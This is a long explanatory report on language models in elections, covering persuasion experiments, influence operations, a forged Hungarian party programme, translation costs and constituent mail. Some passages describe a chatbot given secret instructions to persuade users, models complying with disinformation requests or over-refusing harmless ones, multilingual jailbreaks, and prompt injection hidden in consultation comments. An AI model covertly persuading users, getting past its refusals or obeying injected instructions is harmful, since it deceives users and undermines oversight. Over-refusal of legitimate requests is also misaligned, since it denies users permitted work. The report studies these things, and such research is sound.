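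The persuasive chatbot had few chances to persuade people, raising basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Only a third of the group had encountered the subject in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered it. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits into conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

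Rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect on the people whom the instructions actually reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The chatbot said little about basic income, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and many people had heard its remarks weeks before the final survey. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

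People who used the persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot more persuasive might persuade more people in each conversation but lose users to other chatbots.

The experiment may overstate the effect of normal use, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which created more openings than usual, and because many Americans have no firm view on basic income. It may also understate what a chatbot could do, since the researchers changed only its instructions and did not train it to persuade. The result applies to assistants that slip politics into conversations about other subjects. It is weak evidence about a party's own chatbot, whose users expect politics, or about a leaflet.

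### From a survey to an election

For leaflets and posts, the step from a survey to an election can be written as a simple product:

shift in the vote = effect on the people reached × share of voters reached

Suppose 5% of voters read a party's machine-written leaflet, and it wins over 3 in every 100 of them. The party gains 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 percentage points, or 1,500 votes in an election with a million voters. If those votes all come from its main rival, the gap between the two parties changes by 3,000 votes.

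An effect of 3 points is probably an overestimate. People in a survey are paid to read the text, have no distractions, and usually answer the questions straight afterwards. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Voters also hear from the other side. If a rival's leaflet works equally well and reaches 4% of voters, it cancels 0.12 points and leaves a net shift of 0.03 points.

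The next table varies the invented numbers, still without any reply from opponents.

| Text | Effect on people reached | Voters reached | Shift in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 3 points | 5% | 0.15 points |
| Same leaflet, with a third of the effect left by polling day | 1 point | 5% | 0.05 points |
| Leaflet twice as persuasive | 6 points | 5% | 0.30 points |
| Leaflet with ten times as many readers | 3 points | 50% | 1.50 points |
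| Chatbot conversation | 10 points | 0.5% | 0.05 points |

A chatbot can change fewer votes than a leaflet even when it is more than three times as persuasive, because so few people will choose to discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

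### Does cheap text reach more people?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, also in the table, makes the best argument for taking cheaply produced text seriously. It argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If language models allow campaigns to reach many more voters, they could matter a great deal without writing any better than people do.

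The effect of machine-written text on voters depends on whether the campaign had trouble writing its own. That may be true of a council candidate with no staff, or a party with nobody who can write in a minority language. Such a party can now send a leaflet to voters who would otherwise have received nothing. But a large party already has writers, and it still has to pay for postage and advertising space and get people to read to the end. Covert influence operations have a similar problem, since a fake account without followers has few readers however good its posts are.

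A machine-written leaflet may also just replace one that a person would have written. The experiments on single messages found machine and human text about equally persuasive, so the party would save money but gain no votes unless it spent the savings on reaching more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves it to future research whether persuasion by AI adds to what people already see or displaces it.

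Small shifts can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues point out about their own small effect. In the example with a million voters, the leaflet would have reversed a gap of 2,000 votes. But both sides campaign hardest in close national elections, and voters hear the most from each of them, so even an advantage of 0.15 points would be difficult to keep.

It would also be very hard to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.15-point difference between two groups of voters, researchers would need about 1.7 million people in each group. A party that randomly chose which households got a leaflet would need only about 4,400 people in each group, if everyone who received the leaflet read it and the effect was 3 points.

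### A whole manifesto

None of these experiments tested a whole machine-written manifesto on voters. The single messages had at most 250 words, and in the American conversations the chatbot typically wrote 600 to 800 words. Each text argued for one policy, cause or candidate. A manifesto makes hundreds of promises, and a reader who likes the one on rents may dislike the one on fuel tax, so it would be a mistake to estimate a manifesto's effect by adding up the effects of single messages.

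The party's name matters too. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages lacked the usual cues of political text, such as an author or an institution. A manifesto has a party's name on it, and many readers will have made up their minds about the party before they open it.

Few voters read manifestos, so a machine-written one would mostly reach them through journalists and rival parties, who pick a few promises to report or attack. A realistic experiment would therefore show people news coverage of the manifesto, including what opponents said about it, rather than the document itself.

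## How is cheap political text used to deceive?

Someone who gets a party's leaflet knows whose interests it serves, even if a chatbot wrote it. Deceptive political text hides this. In an influence operation, an organised group tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind the effort, for example by inventing a journalist to sign its articles. A forger puts an opponent's name on a text, such as a manifesto full of taxes that the opponent never proposed. Language models make both kinds of text cheaper to write but don't distribute it, and the documented cases differ most in how the text reached people.

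### A research centre and seven invented journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. It named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators recruited people there to do research, and OpenAI thinks these employees did not know they were working for Russians. The employees, rather than a language model, produced much of what the centre published.

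The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, such as reports to their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, which mainly served to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, one fake recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, had a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

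In one case, the operators reported that they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked Peruvian schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

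The Iranian operation depended much more on the writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the journalists in the Middle East Monitor. Another of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review.

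Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few get above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Johnson reports that these are the first operations OpenAI has considered high-impact, partly because they led to fact-checks and official denials.

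These ratings don't show how many people read or believed the texts. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but most followers never see any particular article. The stories often drew few comments or reactions. The total of almost 100 includes republished articles, so the operators wrote fewer than that. Operators' own reports are poor evidence too, because OpenAI found that the Russians took credit for events they hadn't caused.

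The people behind an influence operation may even want it to be fact-checked. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, a Russian-linked network called Matryoshka posted fake news videos on X. Suspicious email accounts sent many of these posts to Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on Lakmusz's work, suggests that the network may have hoped to spread its messages through the debunking. If so, counting fact-checks as a sign of impact would overstate the impact of operations that report their own posts.

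### What models add in other languages

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), describes several that worked in more than one language. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, generated posts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Doppelganger, a Russian network, translated and edited articles in English and French. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that the models let such groups produce more text and better translations. All of the operations in the report still mixed machine-written material with other content.

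A later Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, also used a model to disguise its writers. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operators usually wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for English, according to Kurs' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT accounts linked to Russia for covert influence campaign*. They also told it to remove signs that they were Russian. For example, Russian has no word for "the", so Russians writing in English sometimes leave it out. A chatbot can correct this in seconds, which makes clumsy English a much less useful clue for investigators.

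Operations don't always post in the local language, even though a model can translate well for almost nothing. The Matryoshka posts about the Hungarian election were all in English, and they appeared on X, which matters much less than Facebook in Hungarian politics. The operators may have wanted to influence foreigners' views of Hungary, or to impress their superiors.

### Do models refuse?

Models refuse some requests. In February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, so a larger effort already existed and didn't depend on this one answer.

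In an early test, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Models Can Consistently Generate High-Quality Content for Election Disinformation Operations*) gave 13 models 2,200 requests for election disinformation in a British setting. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections, and were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective. Such models would hinder honest campaigns, particularly right-wing ones.

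The language of a request can also affect whether a model produces harmful content. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that two OpenAI models were about three times as likely to do so in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. That study covered harmful requests in general, not election disinformation, and companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so neither is a good guide to how a current model would respond to a request in Latvian. Repeating the British test in several languages would be a much better guide.

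A model that refused every openly deceptive request would still write a lot of text that people could use to deceive. Parties have good reasons to ask for a tax programme, and journalists to ask for a better opening paragraph. The deception may start only when someone puts a false name on the finished text.

### The 600-page programme that Tisza didn't write

The best-documented forgery of a party programme comes from the same Hungarian election. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, was challenging Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years. In November 2025 the pro-government news site Index published an unsigned article about what it said was Tisza's detailed economic programme. The site released the full document of more than 600 pages on 1 December, according to Hungarian Conservative's *The Right Guaranteeing Security Won in the Domestic Political Race in December*.

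The document had the believable title "Hungary's Economic Convergence Program 2027–2035", and media reports named well-known people as contributors, according to Magyar Nemzet's *PM Orban Finds One Good Thing About the Tisza Party’s Austerity Package* (2025). The same pro-government paper, in *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025), printed a picture of its chapters with a caption claiming that several signatures authenticated them. Tisza denied at once that the document was genuine. The party's real programme came out more than two months later, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Tisza Party unveils election manifesto with wide-ranging pledges* (2026) reports, and had little in common with it:

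| | Forged programme | Real programme |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Index | Tisza |
| Date | November and December 2025 | 7 February 2026 |
| Length | more than 600 pages | 240 pages |
| Taxes | up to 40% on rent and investment income, much higher prices for alcohol and cigarettes, a tax on cats and dogs | cuts for people on low incomes |

The timing helped the forgers because nobody could compare the document with Tisza's real programme until February, and the party's denial could look like an attempt to hide unpopular plans. Pro-government media later distorted a quotation from a Tisza politician, István Kapitány, so that the party seemed to be hiding its programme. A Fidesz politician then made an AI video of Kapitány saying the words.

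The length probably helped too, because it made the document look like the work of a team of economists. At 300 words a page, 600 pages come to 180,000 words. A person writing 2,000 words a day would need 90 working days to write that much, but a model can do it in hours. Hardly anyone would read it all, and most voters would hear only about the tax on pets.

### Did a model write it?

Several researchers think AI wrote the programme. Szelényi (2026), in *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary’s High-Stakes Election*, mentions "credible indications" that AI generated the text but doesn't list them. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary’s 2026 Election*, call the programme "AI-written", also without giving evidence.

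The most specific evidence comes from the lawsuit over the Index article. Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims* reports that Magyar said the court had established that some of the references didn't exist and were "hallucinated" by AI. This is one side's account of the case. Language models typically invent references, but a human forger can too, and a few invented references don't show who wrote the hundreds of other pages. A model probably wrote at least part of the document, but how much is unknown.

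It is much clearer that Tisza had nothing to do with the document. The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled against Index, which appealed, and the final ruling required the site to publish a correction. Daily News Hungary reports that the rulings cited missing official markings and mistakes about the party's internal structure. Index admitted that the document wasn't connected to Tisza and that all the claims it had based on the document were unfounded. In a separate case, a court ordered Index to correct an article about an earlier forgery, a tax proposal that the site had attributed to Tisza's "economic cabinet", which doesn't exist.

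The rulings didn't depend on whether a machine had written the text. Checking whether a party body exists is ordinary journalism, and it works equally well on human forgeries. The Hungarian media research group Mertek (2026) interviewed journalists at independent news sites. None of their newsrooms had a dedicated tool for detecting AI content, but they could identify a forged programme without one. A factual error alone is a weaker sign of forgery, since Tisza's real programme also contained one. Lakmusz found that the real programme misread price statistics and claimed that some products cost 15 to 24 times as much in 2025 as in 2010.

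Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a researcher at the European University Institute, told Desmarais (*‘Fabricating proof’*, 2026) that Orbán's party created the forged document and leaked it to Index. The reported rulings establish only that the document wasn't Tisza's, not who commissioned it.

### From a website to every household

The government then sent every household a questionnaire, called a national consultation, about the supposed tax plans. Bors, a pro-government tabloid, also prepared a free special edition on them for more than four million households. A court banned its distribution because the publisher should have known that the tax proposals were misleading, since they differed fundamentally from Tisza's official documents. Bors said it would continue because the delivery company hadn't received a formal ban, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over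 Tisza Party misinformation*. Krekó and colleagues report that the edition went to every household despite the ruling.

The legal remedy was slow and small by comparison. Index published its correction only after Magyar had won the election, and the court ordered it to pay 500,000 forints (€1,370) in legal costs. Magyar complained that the correction was in small print at the bottom of the page, although the original story had been on the front page for days.

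It is hard to establish whether the forgery won Fidesz any votes. During the campaign, the economist Zoltán Pogátsa told DW that Fidesz had narrowed Tisza's lead because its message about falling living standards worked well on undecided voters. Tisza still won 138 of the 199 seats. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, concluded that Fidesz's AI material had reached many people but mainly strengthened the views of its core supporters. Much of that material was videos about war, so the conclusion may not apply to the forged programme. EDMO found that the Tisza candidates attacked most by fake news still entered parliament, but Tisza won by such a large margin that they could have lost many votes and still been elected.

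### No audience, or just the ones who got caught?

In 2024 Nimmo argued that AI doesn't solve the main problem of an influence operation, which is getting its content in front of people in a believable way. OpenAI found then that its services had brought none of the operations a significantly larger audience. Hungary supports his argument:

| Text | How it reached people | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
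| Matryoshka's videos and posts | accounts on X, in English | little in Hungary |
| Articles by Storm-1516, a Russian group | new fake news sites and Facebook advertisements | around 100,000 users |
| Forged Tisza programme | news media, a government mailing and a free newspaper | every household |

Szilárd Teczár, a journalist at Lakmusz, estimates that at least 90% of the disinformation in the campaign came from inside Hungary. The forgery spread further than the Russian articles because its promoters already had newspapers and the government's mailing list. The more successful operations in OpenAI's October report also reached people through schools and through outlets they already read.

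Investigators know only about the operations they catch, which can make success look rarer or more common than it is. Suppose that 100 operations are running and 10 of them reach a large audience. If investigators catch 30% of the other 90 but only one of those 10, they will know of 28 operations, and about 4% of them will have reached a large audience. If large audiences attract attention and investigators catch six of the 10 instead, the share will be 18% of 33 known operations.

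Investigators probably miss a lot. The Iranian articles appeared for about 15 months before OpenAI announced the ban. Linvill says the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught, so a group that wrote its own reports might have lasted longer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with any of them. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see its products, and campaign staff contradicted its account of Indonesia's 2024 election.

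Still, journalists will probably notice a false story that reaches millions of voters, even if they never find out who wrote it. The lack of many such stories is decent evidence that covert groups rarely reach a mass audience. It is much weaker evidence that small-scale deception is rare, because an article written for a few hundred officials or a forged letter to one school can deceive its readers without anyone checking where it came from.

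## What does cheap text do to promises, representation and trust?

Language models help honest parties and voters as well as forgers. Parties can publish manifestos and leaflets in languages they could never afford before, and voters can send their representatives a polished letter in seconds. Researchers have decent evidence on how this affects representatives' mail and on how voters say they react when a politician uses AI, but they know much less about its effect on promises.

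### The price of a manifesto in 22 languages

Companies usually charge for a language model by the token. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average. Most other European languages need more, because a model's vocabulary contains fewer of their words whole and has to build the rest from pieces. Suppose they need 2.5 tokens per word. A 30,000-word manifesto in English and 21 other languages then comes to

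30,000 × 1.3 + 21 × 30,000 × 2.5 = 1,614,000 tokens

At the $5 per million tokens that Halterman assumed for labelling manifestos, all 22 versions cost about $8. But prices differ a lot between models and are usually higher for text that a model writes than for text it reads. A party would also pay for discarded drafts and any notes the model makes before it answers. The table therefore includes a deliberately expensive case, with ten times the price and ten times the tokens. The human rates are also assumptions.

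| Task | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes 22 versions | 1.6 million tokens at $5 per million | $8 |
| The same, expensive case | 16 million tokens at $50 per million | $807 |
| Person writes one version | 15 days at $300 | $4,500 |
| People translate it into 21 languages | 630,000 words at $0.15 | $94,500 |
| Native speakers check the model's 22 versions | 660 hours at $40 | $26,400 |

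Even in the expensive case, the model costs less than 1% of what people would charge for the writing and translation. If the party also pays someone to read every version, it saves about 73% instead of 99%, and nearly all of the remaining bill is for checking.

A party could skip the checks. Plenter's test of DeepL translated text into English and back. If half of the errors arose in each direction, a manifesto of 1,500 sentences would have about 32 errors in every translation at the same error rate. Current models probably make fewer. But Minerva Suvanto, who led the study of British and Swedish parliamentary texts, told Chalmers University of Technology that AI-assisted text is often so well written that its writers are more likely to miss the errors.

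### Does free text make a promise weaker?

Parties put a lot of work into their manifestos, which may be part of why people believe them. If a party can get one from a language model in minutes, voters and possible coalition partners might take it less seriously.

But trouble makes a promise believable only if it is greater for a party that doesn't mean it. A promise separates the two kinds of party when

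cost if sincere < benefit of promising < cost if insincere

Suppose a promise to build 50,000 council homes is worth 10 units to any party that makes it. A party that means it loses 2 units winning over members who would rather cut taxes. A party that doesn't mean it loses 14, because it has the same argument with its members and later has to explain to everyone why the homes were never built. Only the sincere party gains overall, so only the sincere party makes the promise. Typing the manifesto takes perhaps another 0.1 units from either party, so removing the typing changes almost nothing.

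On this view, the bargaining before a manifesto and the embarrassment of breaking it commit a party to its promises, and having a model write the text removes neither. Members who wanted lower taxes still have to accept the promised homes, and those who wanted the homes can still complain if the leaders forget the promise.

That reply is mostly right, but it assumes that writing and bargaining are separate, when in practice they overlap. For example, the coordinator of an Austrian manifesto may ask the farmers' association for a passage on milk prices partly because somebody has to write it, and the association gets a say by writing it. A coordinator who can generate the passage with a language model may not ask. The association would then feel less bound by the manifesto, and so might the members of parliament who listen to the association.

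A party could even try to simulate the bargaining. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built models of individual Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records and had each party's models deliberate with one another to see whether the resulting statements cover more of the views inside a party than its official communications do. This could help with a first draft, since it might reveal a disagreement the leadership had overlooked. But the real lawmakers haven't conceded anything, so a statement their simulated versions agree on doesn't commit them.

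### Who gains access to polished text?

Small parties and poor candidates save the most, relative to their budgets, when a language model writes their text. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from October 2026 that "money-strapped campaigns, eager for shortcuts" quickly adopted several AI tools. This fits the finding by Gueorguieva and colleagues that challengers' campaigns produced more AI-written text than incumbents'. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, written before the 2026 midterms, predicted that such tools could spread beyond close national races to state legislators and school board members.

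Rich campaigns have the same tools and more people to run them. The essay cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which most members' firms already used AI regularly. One Republican firm, Push Digital Group, was using it to create hundreds of versions of its clients' advertisements automatically. A school board candidate who gets a decent leaflet for the first time has gained something, but may not get a larger share of voters' attention if everyone else sends more as well.

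In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which works with AI-generated text messages for campaigns, says Democratic campaigns are more hesitant to try new technology than Republican ones. If he is right, cheap text helps Republican campaigns first, regardless of which party has less money.

Machine translation saves a party little money on a short leaflet in a minority language. At the rates in the table, a human translation of a 300-word leaflet costs $45, and checking a machine translation costs $12. The $33 difference probably isn't why a party never printed the leaflet. More likely, nobody in the party knew the language, or the party didn't expect to win enough votes from its speakers. A model solves the first problem only if the party trusts text it can't read. The saving matters more in towns where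 a party would need leaflets in a dozen languages, and for long documents. At the same rates, a 30,000-word document costs $4,500 per language to translate by hand and $1,200 to check.

A machine-translated manifesto lets voters read a party's promises in their own language, but it doesn't by itself give them a say in those promises. If a voter writes back in that language, someone at the party, or another model, has to read the letter.

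### Are parties starting to sound alike?

If every party uses the same few models, their texts could converge. Older models could produce this effect, as when ChatGPT gave near-identical answers for the Swiss governing parties. In Wales, Allen found signs of AI-written speech in all the major parties, so convergence wouldn't be limited to one side of politics.

The evidence from real speeches is about vocabulary. TechRound's *ChatGPT Takes Over The Commons* reports on word counts by the *Pimlico Journal*, which show stock phrases becoming more common in British MPs' speeches after 2022. *How does congressmember use AI* follows words that AI writing overuses through ten years of speeches in the US Congress. It expresses each year's frequency as a z-score, the distance from the normal level in units of the usual variation:

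z = (frequency − average) / standard deviation

If a word normally occurs 10 times per million words, with a standard deviation of 2, a year in which it occurs 16 times per million has a z-score of 3, which would be very unusual by chance. The author tried this measure after rejecting AI detectors for their false positives, and notes that it can show that the words have become more common but can't prove that AI use has increased.

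Neither analysis shows that parties have become more alike. Politicians from different parties could all pick up a fashionable word like "underscore" and still disagree as much as before.

A better test would use embeddings to compare speeches on the same subject before and after 2022. Suppose the average similarity between speeches from different parties rose from 0.50 to 0.58, while similarity within each party rose from 0.60 to 0.68. All the speeches would have moved closer together, but the gap between the two measures would still be 0.10. Only a shrinking gap would suggest that the parties are losing their separate voices. Researchers would also have to allow for events such as wars and pandemics, which make everyone talk about the same things. For now, there is good reason to expect some convergence in style, but no good evidence that parties' promises are converging.

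### A different promise for every group

Language models could also make it easier for a party to make contradictory promises to voters who speak different languages. A party can tell villagers in one language that it will build a bypass and tell those in the next valley, in another language, that it will protect the meadow on the route. Parties could always do this, but they had to pay for each version and trust more people to keep quiet about it. A model can write hundreds of versions, possibly without anyone at the party noticing the contradiction.

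Most tailoring is harmless. A leaflet for tenants about rents and one for farmers about milk prices can both come from the same manifesto. The harder case is a set of promises that don't contradict each other on paper but together cost too much. If a party promises $500 million to each of 20 groups, each promise may look affordable to the group that receives it, but the total is $10 billion.

Companies already make hundreds of variants of an advertisement, so the means to promise different voters conflicting things exist, but none of the well-documented AI campaigns is known to have done this. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its best general one, which gives parties a reason not to bother. But promising people what they want is different from tailoring the arguments, and might work much better, at least until voters compare the promises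 they received.

Journalists can use language models to catch inconsistent promises. If a campaign produces 300 versions of a leaflet, there are 44,850 pairs to compare, more than any newsroom could read. A model can extract the promises from each leaflet, check them against the manifesto in only 300 comparisons, and add up their costs. Akin, a Canadian political journalist, calls AI tools "an invaluable way to process all that text" that reporters in Ottawa receive every day, because a summary can help a newsroom decide where to send its few reporters. Voters may also check promises themselves. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults that found growing use of AI to get political information.

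A model will sometimes flag a conflict where there is none. If it wrongly flags 1% of the sentences in 21 translations of a 1,500-sentence manifesto, a journalist gets 315 false alarms, and someone who reads the language has to check each one. The flagged sentences would also include real translation errors, so a party that had made conflicting promises on purpose could blame the translation.

The more serious limit is that journalists can only compare texts they have. They can collect leaflets and posters from readers and save public posts, but a text message or a chatbot conversation may exist only on one voter's phone. OPB quotes a warning that people can lead AI chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice, and the candidate might never find out. So the tools help journalists more with published text, where parties already had to be careful, than with private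 messages.

### Letters to legislators

Voters' letters to legislators are also part of representation. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether American state legislators would treat machine-written letters differently from human-written ones. In *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their account of the experiment for Brookings, they say students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, on these letters and had it write more.

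Researchers sent 32,398 messages to 7,132 legislators, or four or five each, according to The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023). Students wrote half of the messages and GPT-3 wrote the other half, as The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* explains. The response rates for the two kinds differed by only 2% overall and were the same on three of the six issues.

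Replies are a rough measure, because an assistant may answer without wondering who wrote the letter, or may wonder and answer anyway to be safe. The students weren't real constituents, so the experiment compared two kinds of invented letter. It shows that legislators' offices could not reliably screen out letters from a 2020 model, but not that the letters changed legislators' views or votes. Models now write much better, so the gap in reply rates would probably be smaller today.

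The biggest change is that mass-produced messages no longer have to be repetitive, because a language model can easily word each one differently. In 2017 someone flooded the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, with fake public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Kreps said in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* that the agency could tell they were fake because so many of them repeated each other.

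### When letters stop measuring effort

Davey, who worked in a British MP's office for 18 months, describes a large and growing number of campaign emails that take a constituent less than a minute to send and the office hours to answer. In a 2026 survey, MPs' staff estimated that email had doubled in a year, and 64% said they were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half the year before. One staffer thought that half of the office's emails contained AI content.

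These are the impressions of overworked people, and some of the increase must come from websites that send a ready-made letter at the click of a button, without AI. The workload is real, though. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he gets over 500 emails a week. At three minutes each, 500 emails take 25 hours, and twice as many would take 50, more than a full-time job.

An email that a chatbot wrote can still come from a constituent with a real problem. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while weekly use rose from 12% to 17%. An office that ignored every machine-written letter would ignore many such constituents, including some who find it hard to write a formal letter themselves.

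Politicians could use mail to judge how much the writers cared about an issue, though it was never a good sample of public opinion. In a constituency of 70,000 voters, 500 emails a week come from less than 1% of them, and people who write to politicians aren't typical. But somebody who spent an evening on a letter about a bus route evidently cared about it. When the same letter takes a minute, an MP learns about as much from 200 of them as from 200 signatures on a petition. Team Mirai's chatbot had a similar effect, since it brought in far more proposals but the number the party used did not increase nearly as much.

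Representatives can still learn what people want in other ways, such as polls and meetings, and models may help with the polls. Gudiño-Rosero used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 policies taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Fine-tuned models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of the volunteers also gave a more accurate picture of the whole group than the sample alone. But volunteers may differ from other Brazilians, so the method could still be wrong about the country as a whole.

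When a model summarises a consultation, a participant can hide an instruction to it in an ordinary-looking comment, for example to treat one view as the consensus. A successful attack of this kind, called prompt injection, needs only one comment, rather than the thousands needed to flood a mailbox. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on data from a British deliberation experiment and found that reasoning before answering makes models more robust to them.

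### Should the answer come from a machine too?

Davey argues that if the public won't accept more spending on MPs' staff, it should let MPs' offices use AI to answer mass campaigns, so that staff have time for harder cases. Staffing budgets have already risen by more than 68% since 2018. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* offers some early support for the idea. It describes two 2023 experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, and concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive.

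Many people dislike MPs using AI on principle. Davey cites a poll in which almost half of respondents opposed any such use. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told PoliticsHome that using ChatGPT to answer constituents makes a mockery of the role, according to TechRound. A practical objection is that if one chatbot writes the letter and another writes the reply, the constituent may be satisfied and the MP may never learn that 40 people in one street have damp flats. An office that lets a model draft replies would still need to count the problems constituents report and have a person look at them.

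### How voters react when they find out

Most US adults say they would like a candidate less if they found out that AI had helped write a speech they liked. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, 71% said this, 3% said they would like the candidate more, and 25% said it would make no difference. This was the most negative reaction to any of the seven situations in the survey. The equivalent figure was 56% for a news article and 38% for a song.

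Newer surveys have found similar results. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a national survey for the American political consultants' foundation that found this discomfort. *The Economist*'s September 2026 analysis of parliamentary speeches, published in Croatian by Jutarnji list as *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), also describes resistance among voters.

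Pew's finding is limited evidence of how AI use would affect elections. Pew asked about an imaginary candidate, didn't ask how much less people would like them, and didn't say whether AI had written the whole speech or only corrected the punctuation. A loyal supporter can be disappointed and still vote the same way. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label didn't make a policy message less persuasive, so voters may well accept an argument but think less of the politician who had AI write it.

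That gives politicians a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a candidate loses 4 points of approval by disclosing AI help and 6 points if a journalist exposes it. Hiding it is better on average whenever

chance of exposure × 6 < 4

which means whenever the chance is below two-thirds. Santalucia told OPB that clients who buy AI text messages don't want publicity, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because it's unclear how the public will react. The risk of exposure is growing, though, now that *The Economist* has named individual MPs.

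### Suspicion of honest text

Some people worry that voters will stop believing any political text comes from a person. A letter that an MP spent an hour writing would then get no more credit than one from a chatbot, so MPs would have less reason to write letters themselves.

AI-written text doesn't seem to have made people suspicious of personal messages yet. AM 920 The Answer's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* describes a study in which people judged senders more harshly when they learned that AI had written the message. If they weren't told, they assumed a person had written it. Those who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than those who never used it. Readers may be less trusting of a politician's letter, since they don't share the history with a politician that they share with a friend, and politicians have speechwriters.

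Some in parliament already suspect members of using chatbots to write speeches. Reader and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo", spotting stock phrases in other members' speeches. Suppose a chatbot wrote 10 of 100 speeches, and a phrase appears in half of those and a tenth of the others. The players will hear it in 5 machine-written speeches and 9 human ones, so about two-thirds of their suspicions will be wrong. Smith similarly doubts detectors in Canada, where members read out so many formulaic speeches that some may be mistaken for machine-written ones.

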